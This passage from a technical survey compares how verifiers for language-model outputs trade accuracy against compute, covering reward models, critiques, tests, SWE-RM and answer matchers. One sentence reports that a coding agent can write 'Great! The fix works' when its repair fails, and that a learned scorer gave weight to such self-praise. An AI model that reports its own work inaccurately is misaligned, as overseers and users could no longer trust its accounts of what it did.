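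This count treats a critique as equal in length to a solution. Singhi and colleagues add a factor λ for the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution:

$$C = N(1 + \lambda M)$$

The formula assumes that the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, writes both the solutions and the critiques. A model with P parameters uses about 2P operations per token, so P cancels out and only the lengths of the solutions and critiques matter. The trained verifiers in the paper's experiments could write critiques twice as long as the solutions. With λ = 2, the example above uses as much compute as generating 272 solutions.

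### Scoring against critiques at equal budgets

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (October 2025) compared the two approaches on AIME 2025 with the cost of verification included. A 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote between 2 and 128 candidates per problem. The learned reward model had 1.5 billion parameters and read only the final write-up of each candidate, without the long reasoning before it. The generative verifier, Heimdall, was a trained version of the 32-billion-parameter model and wrote between 1 and 32 critiques per candidate. These are the average costs for one problem with 32 candidates:

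| Work | Operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the candidates | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring each candidate | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| One critique of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not given |
| Two critiques of each | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

Scoring added 2% to the computation and almost nothing to the wait, but the reward model alone chose badly. With 32 candidates, its top-scoring answer was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority vote. Adding up the scores behind each answer raised this to 68.8%. Another rule, which reached 69.1%, takes the average score of the n candidates that share an answer and subtracts a penalty for small groups:

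$$\text{average score} - 0.5\,\frac{\ln N}{n+1}$$

In the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, three of ten candidates gave 616 and four gave 504. The penalty is 0.29 for 616 and 0.23 for 504, so the rule selects 616 if its average score is at least 0.06 higher. The generative verifier used a similar rule.

The generative verifier did best with two critiques per candidate. With two, it was more accurate than combining scores with the vote only at budgets above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes, per problem. With one critique per candidate, it was less accurate at every size tested.

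The largest gap was 15.3 points, at 13.8 minutes. Judging by the timings, this is probably because 13.8 minutes is barely enough to write one or two candidates and critique each twice, but enough to write and score 16. At about 24 minutes, the choice is between 8 candidates with critiques and 32 with scores, and the critiques are then worth the time they take.

Part of the difference in computation comes from the size of the models. A reward model with 32 billion parameters would need roughly 20 times as much computation to read the same text, but it still wouldn't have to write thousands of tokens one after another. The thresholds also apply only to this generator and this GPU. More GPUs would shorten the wait without reducing the computation.

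### More solutions or more critiques?

Singhi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about critiques and majority vote in April 2025. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a trained generative verifier writing 32 critiques per solution matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. Once they counted the critiques, it needed eight times as much computation to match the vote. The multiples below compare the generative verifier's computation with that of the vote:

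| Generator and problems | To match the vote | To reach the reported gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

On MATH, the vote stops improving at around 128 solutions, so drawing more doesn't help. Critiques become useful at that point, especially on hard problems. On AIME 2024, they almost doubled the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, at 256 times the computation. Some gains were much smaller. The gains of 1.7% on 128 MATH problems and 2.5% on 64 GPQA problems amount to about two problems each.

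A developer who does use critiques still has to divide the budget. Singhi and colleagues tried combinations of up to 128 solutions and 128 critiques per solution with Llama-3.1-8B, found the best combination at each budget, and fitted a curve to each quantity:

$$N \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad M \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, the best number of solutions is 3.7 times as large and the best number of critiques is 2.5 times as large. The exponents for solutions and critiques were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. In all three cases, both numbers should grow with the budget, but the number of solutions should grow faster because a verifier can't select a correct solution that the generator never wrote.

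The exponents are only a rough guide. The compute used is always at least λNM, so the two exponents can't add up to more than 1 in the long run. Those for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B do, so their curves must bend somewhere beyond the budgets tested.

Iyengar later tried an adapted version of the rule in other settings. This version started with one verifier call per answer at the smallest budget and always used the most accurate generator. On average, it fell short of the best possible allocation by about 12 points on MATH, 1.2 points on GPQA, and 0.05 points on MATH-500.

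The 12-point loss is weak evidence against the exponents. At small budgets, a single answer from Llama-3-70B exceeded the whole budget, so the rule produced no answers. Three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model would have solved 36% of the problems. Iyengar notes that the original study did not address how to choose between generators.

The best way to divide a budget depends on how much extra judge calls help. On GPQA, always using one judge call per answer lost 2.6 points and always using nine lost 3.8, so the adapted rule did better than either. On MATH-500, one call was nearly ideal because extra calls added little.

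Iyengar instead proposes measuring this first, on a small set of tasks with known answers, and then using the success formula to plan the budget. The best version of this method came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best allocation in each setting. The measurements themselves require labelled answers, typically 8 to 64 per task.

When a verifier only accepts or rejects, stopping at the first accepted candidate can also save money, because that candidate is as good a choice as a random one from a larger accepted set. In Iyengar's simulations of programming contests, stopping early gave about the same success rate while using 5 to 25% less of the budget.

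### When running a program is no longer cheap

For those contests, Iyengar counted running a test as free. That is reasonable when a short program reads a few numbers, prints an answer and makes no lasting changes, because running it takes very little compute compared with having a model write thousands of tokens.

Checking software repairs takes more preparation. The tests have to run inside the whole project, with the right versions of the libraries it depends on. Each patch also needs a fresh copy of the project, because files changed by one patch could affect the tests of the next. Han and colleagues count the tokens used to write the tests but not the time or computing needed to run them, so their totals understate the resources this kind of check uses.

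One advantage of tests is that the same set can check every candidate. In Han and colleagues' main experiment, a model verifier used an average of 51,700 tokens on each candidate, mostly to read what the agent had done. At that rate, with five or more candidates, one set of tests uses fewer tokens than having the verifier read them all.

The changes a desktop agent makes to a computer may be the only evidence of what it did. If the task was to change a setting, the last screenshot may not show that setting, so a verifier may have to open the settings page. A second independent check then has to start with the computer in the same state as it was for the first.

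Cui and colleagues describe two ways to restore that state. The system can save a snapshot of the virtual machine, which takes up storage and is slow to load, or it can repeat the agent's actions, which may not produce the same result. They do not measure how long either method takes. They work around the problem by letting the verifier look at files, pages and settings but not change them, so that several checks can run one after another on the same machine.

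A single check can take many steps. A verifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 17.4 steps to judge a desktop task, while the same model took 28.5 to attempt one. When the verifier was limited to the recorded screenshots, it took 6.4 steps and produced less than half as much output, but its agreement with the benchmark's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

### Cheaper checks for coding agents

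Checking outputs can use more tokens than generating them. In the standard procedure for the DeepSWE-Preview agent, a model reads and scores all 16 attempts at an issue and keeps the best half. Regression tests and newly written tests narrow these down, and the model's scores decide among those that remain. Han and colleagues found that this checking used about 1,035,000 tokens per issue, compared with 850,000 to generate the attempts. Token counts somewhat overstate the burden of checking, since reading a token is quicker than writing one.

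LatentSift replaces the first reading. As the generator works, it computes internal states, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. LatentSift compares these with the states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training attempts, combines the result with a small trained scorer, and keeps half the candidates. The model verifier then reads only the attempts that also pass the tests, about four per issue.

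| Agent | Verification tokens per issue | With LatentSift | Issues resolved | With LatentSift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1,035,000 | 392,000 | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| CWM | 930,000 | 467,000 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| R2EGym-32B | 600,000 | 305,000 | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| R2EGym-14B | 575,000 | 291,000 | 43.3% | 43.0% |

The saving is large, but a much simpler filter sometimes does almost as well. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps resolved 47.6% of issues with R2EGym-32B, practically the same as LatentSift. With DeepSWE-Preview, this filter resolved 58.4%, fewer than LatentSift, so the internal states did help there. Neither LatentSift nor Kim and colleagues' verifier can be used to check the work of a model that provides only its output.

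Another way to save computation is to check less often during the work. In mathematics, Chen et al. (2025) adjusted how often the verifier ran, which cut computation by over 52% and improved accuracy (*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*). *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports a smaller saving on MATH-500, where filtering intermediate steps before verification cut verifier calls from 64 to 54, while accuracy rose from 45.0% to 51.8%.

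Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Verifier*, apply this idea to coding agents. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action the agent proposes, such as opening a file or editing a function. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. This happened on fewer than 4% of steps. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved, with costs relative to running the agent once without checks:

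| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Three full attempts, then a choice | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, judged by untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, judged by SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

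The gains in accuracy are uncertain. A 1.7-point improvement is about nine issues out of 500, and the MiniMax result without checks has a spread of ±1.4 points. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for MiniMax using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, but did not tune it separately for DeepSeek. The difference in cost between selective checks and the other methods is much clearer.

The costs of 1.09 and 1.13 leave out the small model's computation, which Zou and colleagues set to zero. The true costs are higher because the small model scores a proposal at every step. The reported figures also leave out training, for which GPT-5.6 labelled 30,000 actions. Without that training, the same small model resolved 76.9% of issues with MiniMax at a cost of 1.20, so most of the improvement did not require the training.

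Checks could pay for themselves by keeping the agent from wasting steps. Zou and colleagues estimate that, even if the small model's work is free, checking 5% of steps must shorten the run by 3% to break even, and checking every step must shorten it by 42%. The largest reduction they saw was 19%, when DeepSeek's own model judged every step. With SWE-Verifier, MiniMax's runs stayed the same length and DeepSeek's became slightly longer.

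## Which kind of verifier picks the best candidate?

A comparison of verifiers is fair only if they all choose from the same candidates. Results depend on how often the generator is right and what kinds of mistakes it makes, so a verifier that raises one coding agent's score from 34% to 51% isn't necessarily better than one that raises another's from 67% to 75%. The number of candidates also has to match, because the best verifier for a small pool may not be the best for a large one.

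The verifiers being compared should also have similar compute and training budgets. In software repair, one verifier may need a large model to explore the project and write tests, while another reads each attempt once and returns a score. If an old verifier was trained on 3,000 examples and a new one on 100,000, the difference in their results reflects the amount of training data more than the type of verifier.

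Finally, the standard for judging correctness should be independent of the verifiers. Mathematics benchmarks come close to this because a judge or reward model has no access to the answer key. Software benchmarks usually judge correctness with another test suite, and OpenAI's audits found mistakes in such suites. SWE-bench also grades a repair partly on whether tests that passed before still pass, so a verifier that runs the project's old tests is probably checking part of the grade directly. A reward model trained on test results has a similar advantage because it has learned to predict the kind of grade the benchmark gives.

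### Many weak verifiers on mathematics and science

One of the better comparisons for mathematics and science questions uses data released with *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025), which introduced a method for combining unreliable verifiers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 100 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 646 GPQA questions, and eight language model judges and 19 reward models assessed them.

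Weaver turns each verifier's output into a vote to accept or reject, then gives more weight to the more reliable verifiers. Estimating reliability normally requires labelled answers, but Weaver uses weak supervision, a family of statistical methods that combine unreliable labels without knowing the true ones (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025).

The basic idea is that accurate verifiers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. In the simplest version, there are three verifiers that make mistakes independently. Each is right more than half the time, and equally often on right and wrong candidates. If α₁ is the accuracy of verifier 1 and g₁₂ is how often verifiers 1 and 2 agree, then

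$$(2\alpha_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}$$

Suppose verifier 1 agrees with each of the other two 66% of the time, and those two agree with each other 58% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 90% for verifier 1 and 70% for each of the others, without using any labeled answers.

The best weight for each vote is then ln(α/(1 − α)), which is 2.20 for verifier 1 and 0.85 for each of the others. If verifier 1 rejects a candidate that the other two accept, the weighted vote rejects it by 2.20 to 1.70, although a plain majority vote would accept it.

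The estimate goes wrong when verifiers share mistakes. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 are still right 70% of the time but now often make the same errors, so that they agree 80% of the time. The formula then puts their accuracy at 89% and verifier 1's at 71%, because it counts agreement on errors as evidence of accuracy. The weighted vote would then follow the two worse verifiers. Language model judges share many of their mistakes, so any method of this kind has to account for the dependence or risk giving more weight to less accurate verifiers.

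In October 2026, Iyengar used the released data to compare two ways of choosing an answer. One submits the candidate with the highest Weaver score. The other asks judges to accept or reject candidates and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. The ranges are for 4 to 64 candidates:

| Selection | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Weaver score | 86–93% | about 43% |
| Judges accept or reject | about 81% | 46–49% with one call per answer |

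The combined score clearly beats the judges on mathematics but does worse than they do on science. On GPQA, it trails by more when the judges vote, because extra calls improved their results there.

The judges scored 81% on MATH-500, which is higher than the average ceiling of about 72% given earlier for the same data. That average probably excludes problems where every candidate answer was right and any selector would succeed.

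Part of Weaver's lead on MATH-500 may come from the selection rule. The judge-based method submits a random accepted candidate, though it could have ranked the candidates, for example by how many of the eight judges accepted each one. Weaver's score also uses 19 reward models that the judge-based method doesn't. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the weighting, the reward models or the ranking. It also doesn't include majority vote on these answers, so it can't show whether either method beats picking the most common answer.

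The loss on GPQA is harder to explain by the selection rule, because ranking should normally help, yet the answers with the highest combined scores were often wrong. Iyengar does not identify the cause, but it may be that many reward models learn mostly from mathematics. That would fit the results of Lee and colleagues, whose generative verifier for whole answers beat both of their reward models on GPQA.

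The GPQA result is also hard to reconcile with the claims made for Weaver. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond is a smaller, more carefully checked part of GPQA, so the two results cover different sets of questions. They could both be correct, but then Weaver's success would depend heavily on the choice of questions, and it would need testing on each new type of task.

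If the combined score works on a task, using it need not require much compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate the whole collection of verifiers, and report that it preserves up to 98.7% of the full method's accuracy.

### Tests and a learned scorer on the same repairs

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison in software. Its agent, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, resolved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. Both kinds of verifier then chose from the same 26 attempts per issue, from which a perfect selector would have resolved 64.4%.

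The test-based verifier uses a second 32-billion-parameter model, trained to write tests. This model can explore the project, read its existing tests and run code before writing a script of ten new tests. The system also runs the project's regression tests. A repair that does worse on the regression tests than the best repair gets zero points. Every other repair gets one point for each new test it passes.

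The other verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that doesn't run any code. It reads the issue, the full record of the agent's work and the final patch, and predicts "YES" or "NO". Its score is the probability of "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". It writes no critique, so it works like a learned reward model.

Selecting candidates by tests alone resolved 43.7% of the 500 issues, and selecting them with the learned reward model resolved 42.8%, a gap of 0.9 points, or fewer than five issues. If the two methods' choices led to different outcomes on 15% of the issues, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 1.7 points in either direction, so this result doesn't show which method is better.

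Combining the tests and the reward model resolved 51.0%, an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. Tests alone achieved 31% of the gain that a perfect selector would have made over a single attempt, the reward model alone 28%, and the combination 55%.

### How the combination works

Jain and colleagues keep only the n repairs with the highest learned scores, then add the learned score to the test score:

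$$s^{\text{combined}} = \begin{cases} s^{\text{learned}} + s^{\text{tests}} & \text{if the learned score is among the top } n \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learned score is used to remove some repairs before the tests count. Among those that remain, it can only break ties between repairs with the same test score, because the test score is a whole number and the learned score lies between 0 and 1.

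Here are four invented repairs, with n = 3. Only A is right:

| Repair | Regression tests | New tests passed | Learned score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | all pass | 7 | 0.81 | 7.81 |
| B (wrong) | all pass | 7 | 0.62 | 7.62 |
| C (wrong) | all pass | 8 | 0.15 | removed |
| D (wrong) | one fails | 7, set to 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The tests alone would pick C, which passes a faulty test that A fails, and the learned score alone would pick D, which breaks something that used to work. Combining them picks A. But if C's learned score had been 0.65, C would have stayed in the pool in place of B and won with 8.65, so the method still depends on the learned score to filter out repairs that benefit from bad tests.

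The gain from combining the two verifiers depends on their having different weaknesses. The main weakness of the tests was that, on most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked right and wrong repairs. Many tests passed on the original faulty program, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the correct repair, mostly because they contained errors. When several repairs pass the same tests, the learned score can be used to choose between them.

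Jain and colleagues call a test "toxic" if a wrong repair passes it and the right one fails it, as with the bad leap-year test described earlier. Such tests were rare overall, but on a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests. Removing repairs with low learned scores limits the harm. Without that step, the combination resolved 49.8% of issues instead of 51.0%, a difference of only six issues.

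The learned reward model relied heavily on the agent's record of its work. A version trained to read only the issue and the patch picked patches that resolved 37.6% of the issues, down from 42.8%, even though the patch alone determines whether the repair is right. In one failed attempt on SymPy, the model gave the most attention to comments by the agent such as "Great! The fix works," which an agent can write even when the repair doesn't work.

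This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The record also contains the commands the agent ran and their output, including any tests it wrote. A reward model that uses those results is using real evidence, so not all of the 5.2-point drop comes from ignoring empty self-praise. Attention in a single example is also weak evidence of what caused the verdict.

Jain and colleagues then varied the tests that they combined with the learned score:

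| Tests combined with the learned score | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Regression tests only | 47.4% |
| With new tests by Agentless | 48.8% |
| With new tests by the trained model | 51.0% |

More than half of the improvement came from regression tests that already existed, so no model had to write them. The benchmark's grading also includes regression tests, so some of this gain may come from that overlap. The gain is still useful to a user who wants to avoid breaking a working program.

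Writing more tests also improved the result more than making more repair attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the combination's result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the test-writing model five more times raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually took less compute than repair attempts.

### Larger learned scorers

Eight months later, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) changed the comparison with a much larger training effort. Its reward model has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion at a time, and was trained on about 100,000 attempts at software issues. For the comparison, the researchers had three agents make 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, and every verifier chose from the same attempts. DeepSWE's verifiers are improved versions of the two from R2E-Gym.

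| Verifier | Type | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | none | not given | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym | learned | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE | learned | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | learned | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The two DeepSWE verifiers score within 1.4 points of each other for all three agents. Tests and the learned reward model were similarly close in R2E-Gym. Neither approach led consistently until SWE-RM, which beats the best test-based verifier by 4.6 to 7.4 points.

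When used to choose among attempts by the strongest agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, three of the four older verifiers did worse than submitting a single attempt, and the fourth gained only 0.6 points. A verifier that works well for a weak agent may therefore be useless for a strong one, even on the same tasks.

SWE-RM's advantage probably owes a lot to how much it can read. Agents' records are long, and most earlier learned verifiers for software could take in about 32,000 tokens. Shum and colleagues varied this limit while choosing among Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts:

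| Limit in tokens | Attempts it could score | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, selection gained only 0.4 points over a single attempt because the model couldn't score seven out of eight attempts. This low coverage, shown in the middle column, limited the result more than bad judgement did. The older learned verifiers may have had the same problem.

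The amount of training data mattered too. SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on 2,636 attempts and R2E-Gym's on 3,321. In Shum and colleagues' tests, models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, as did the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021. Beyond about 25,000 attempts, more data improved selection only slightly.

SWE-RM may also have had an advantage on two of the agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, because its training data included their attempts. It beat the next best verifier by 7.4 and 7.0 points on those agents' attempts, compared with 4.2 on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, which contributed no training data. However, training on an agent's own attempts may not explain this difference. When Shum and colleagues trained one version only on attempts by the agent to be judged and another only on attempts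 by Claude Sonnet 4, the first did just 0.4 points better.

### A scorer that has read the solution

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain. Selecting from eight attempts raised its 32-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, the learned verifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4% and one from the OpenHands project reached 59.6%.

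The verifier in SWE-World simulates running the tests without executing any code. It reads a repair, reasons about what would happen if the tests ran, writes a test report and ends with a verdict of 0 or 1. The system does this three times for each repair and submits the one with the highest average verdict.

But this verifier's input includes the benchmark's official tests, the correct repair, and an analysis of the bug that another model wrote after seeing both. Its instructions are to compare the attempt with the correct repair. The other two verifiers receive none of this, so the 13.2-point gain is not evidence about choosing a repair when the correct one is unknown, and it should be grouped with results from judges that receive an answer key.

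Even with the key, the simulation is a poor substitute for running the tests. On a separate set of attempts, the verifier's verdict matched the real test result 75.4% of the time. Together with the reported precision and recall, this implies that it accepted about 27% of the wrong repairs and rejected 23% of the right ones. Running the official tests would reproduce the benchmark's grade, except where tests give inconsistent results.

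Simulation can still be useful when the tests exist but the project won't run, for example because an old library is missing. Sun and colleagues designed it mainly to train agents without setting up a working copy of every project. In a smaller training experiment, adding written reasoning raised the verifier's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

### Are tests still needed?

SWE-RM shows that a learned reward model can be better than model-written tests at choosing repairs, though tests may still be necessary.

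SWE-RM depended on tests for its training labels. Shum and colleagues labelled each training attempt as right or wrong by running the reproduction tests supplied with each issue. They tried to limit the effect of bad tests by removing issues that no attempt had solved, since an over-strict test can make every attempt fail. Tests that accept wrong repairs are harder to find this way because they produce successes, so SWE-RM may have inherited some of their errors.

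The learned verifier in this comparison is also newer than the models that write tests. SWE-RM was trained on about 30 times as much data as the learned verifier in R2E-Gym, and no test-writing model in the comparison was developed with similar effort. A better test-writing model might close some of the gap.

The table doesn't include a combination of verifiers. DeepSWE's selector uses its two verifiers together, but Shum and colleagues tested them only separately. They also did not combine SWE-RM with tests for selection. In R2E-Gym, combining two verifiers of nearly equal quality added at least 7 points. The gain would probably be smaller with SWE-RM, since a stronger learned score leaves fewer errors for tests to correct. But regression tests would still catch a repair that looks convincing but breaks another part of the program, and they take little work to add if a working copy of the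 project is already available.

Learned verifiers also struggle most when wrong programs are nearly right. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured this with the verifiers described earlier, which pick the one right program from a short list. A random choice would be right 32% of the time. In the easy lists, the wrong programs fail at least half of the tests, while in the hard lists they pass 70 to 90%.

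| Size of verifier | Easy lists | Hard lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.6% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 66.8% |

With the longest reasoning the researchers allowed in training, the largest model's error rate is almost three times as high on the hard lists. Running the benchmark's tests would separate the right programs from the wrong ones, but only because those tests define which programs are right. A few weaker tests might also miss the difference. The result suggests that running code adds most when candidates look alike but behave differently on a few inputs.

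For software repair, the best-supported approach is to use a learned reward model trained on many tested attempts, along with regression tests to remove repairs that break working code. The evidence for adding regression tests comes from R2E-Gym, whose agent was much weaker than current ones.

### Equally good selectors can score very differently

Best-of-N looks only at which candidate comes first within each task. Two verifiers can therefore be equally good at selection and have quite different scores. Take four invented attempts at two issues:

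| | Right attempt | Wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Issue 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

This verifier picks the right attempt for both issues. But a wrong attempt at issue 1 scores higher than the right attempt at issue 2, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept one wrong attempt and reject one right attempt.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures this kind of error. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, the right attempt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 even though selection is perfect. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from real success rates. If attempts that score 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, the scores are badly calibrated, even if they rank the attempts correctly.

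Shum and colleagues found two reward models that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. The first had an AUC 0.095 higher and a calibration error about a third as large. An agent trained with the first model as its reward improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Both models were trained on 20,000 attempts. The first model's training data had two correct attempts for every incorrect one and came from several agents and several collections of issues. The second model's data had four incorrect attempts for every correct one, all from a single collection and none from the agent in question. Best-of-N results alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the first model.

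AUC is also an unreliable guide to selection. SWE-RM and SWE-Gym's verifier had nearly the same AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts (0.783 and 0.776), but SWE-RM's selections resolved 62.0% of the issues and SWE-Gym's resolved 51.2%. Part of the reason may be that these AUCs pool attempts at all the issues. A verifier can raise a pooled AUC by giving higher scores to attempts at easy issues, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue. Iyengar found this effect in the R2E-Gym data, where the AUC was 0.79 across all issues and 0.75 within individual issues.

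Good calibration also helps a system decide when to follow up a quick, unreliable check with a slow, reliable one, such as inspection by a person. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* proves that the best policy for such a system uses two thresholds. It accepts candidates that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the reliable check. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, the system would accept the attempt that scored 0.9 in the example above, reject the one that scored 0.1, and send the other two to the reliable check. The value of the quick check depends on its calibration and on how often it gives scores near 0 or 1. If most scores fall in the middle, the system runs the reliable check almost every time.

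### The evidence by type of task

None of the studies reviewed here tests all the families of verifier on the same candidates. Iyengar's data cover the widest range, with judges, reward models, tests and majority votes, but the judges and reward models assess mathematics and science answers, while the tests check programs. A direct comparison is difficult partly because the families need different inputs. For example, Lean needs a formal statement and a test suite needs something to run, and few tasks provide both.

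The recommendations below therefore come from separate comparisons, and their gains aren't comparable between rows. Some rows rest on results discussed in earlier sections.

| Task | Best-supported verifier | Size of gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short final answer | majority vote combined with learned scores | 2.5 points over majority vote on AIME 2025 | moderate; little left to gain with strong generators, and translation into Lean adds even less there |
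| Graduate-level science questions | several judge calls per answer | 1.2 to 4.8 points over one call on GPQA | weak; one older generator |
| Programming contest problems | running candidates on searched inputs and voting on the outputs | 7.6 to 11.5 points over one try | moderate; five benchmarks, one research group |
| Software repair, one method | large learned reward model trained on tested attempts | 7.6 to 10.4 points over one attempt | moderate; same attempts for every verifier, but graded by tests |
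| Software repair, combined | tests together with a learned reward model | 7.3 points over tests alone | moderate; one weak agent, and no trial with SWE-RM |
| Questions that need web search | model verifier that splits the question into parts | 8.2 points with four candidates | weak; the effect of new searches is not separate |
| Theorems already stated in Lean | proof checker | no comparison needed | strong, if someone has checked the statement |
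| Exact rules on length or format | constraint checker | no measured gain in selection | strong for the rules, none for the rest of the reply |
| Essays and open-ended advice | none established | no measured gain | weak; no independent measure of truth |

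## Do good selectors also make good training rewards?

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will work as a training reward, because a model in training changes in response to the verdicts. A mistake that was rare at the start can become common. Training is easier than selection in one respect, because it usually comes with an answer key, so the verifier often only has to decide whether two answers match.

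In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, a verifier's mistake on one answer can affect how the model learns from others. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

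If a correct verifier scores the ten answers to Mrs. Lim's problem, the three 616s get +1.53 each and the other seven answers get −0.65. If the verifier also accepts 504, the 616s and the 504s all get +0.65. Training then makes the model write both answers more often, and the verifier will keep accepting 504. If the verifier accepts all ten answers, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

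In best-of-N, a wrong verdict affects only one answer, while in training it can also affect later answers by changing the model. Shum and colleagues found two reward models almost equally good at selecting repairs, but one of them made training collapse, possibly because of this difference.

### Matching an answer to the key

Suppose the key to a probability question is 1/2 and the model's response ends with 0.5. A matching program works in three steps:

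1. **Extraction:** it finds the final answer, usually by looking for a box that the instructions told the model to put around it.
2. **Normalization:** it removes spaces, dollar signs and formatting commands, so that a typeset fraction becomes plain 1/2.
3. **Comparison:** it compares the two answers as text, as numbers or as algebra.

A text comparison rejects 0.5 because the two strings differ. A numeric comparison converts both to 0.5 and accepts the answer. A symbolic comparison subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero, which also works for answers with variables, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

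Numeric comparison needs a tolerance to accept rounded answers such as 0.333 for 1/3, but a badly chosen tolerance also accepts wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found a matcher that rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 up. A tolerance of 0.01% of the correct answer would produce this pattern, and would wrongly accept 10,001 when a question asks for an exact count and the correct count is 10,000.

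Xin measured false rejects by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Across 307,420 verdicts, acceptance rates for four widely used matchers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% on the same inputs. *Checking the Checkers* notes that even two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of the rewrites, and that spaces and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures.

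### Harder answers

Matching gets harder when the answer is an equation, a set or a matrix. In one example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the rule-based matcher Math-Verify rejected −4in because the answer key had −4ni, with the imaginary unit in a different typeface. In another, it rejected a correct infinite product that used the letter m where the key used n.

In a set of 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed but two human annotators agreed with each other, Math-Verify was right on 10, or 6%, and o3 was right on the other 94%. Math-Verify's overall accuracy is much higher, because this set includes only disputed cases. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted 88 of these answers and wrongly rejected 70.

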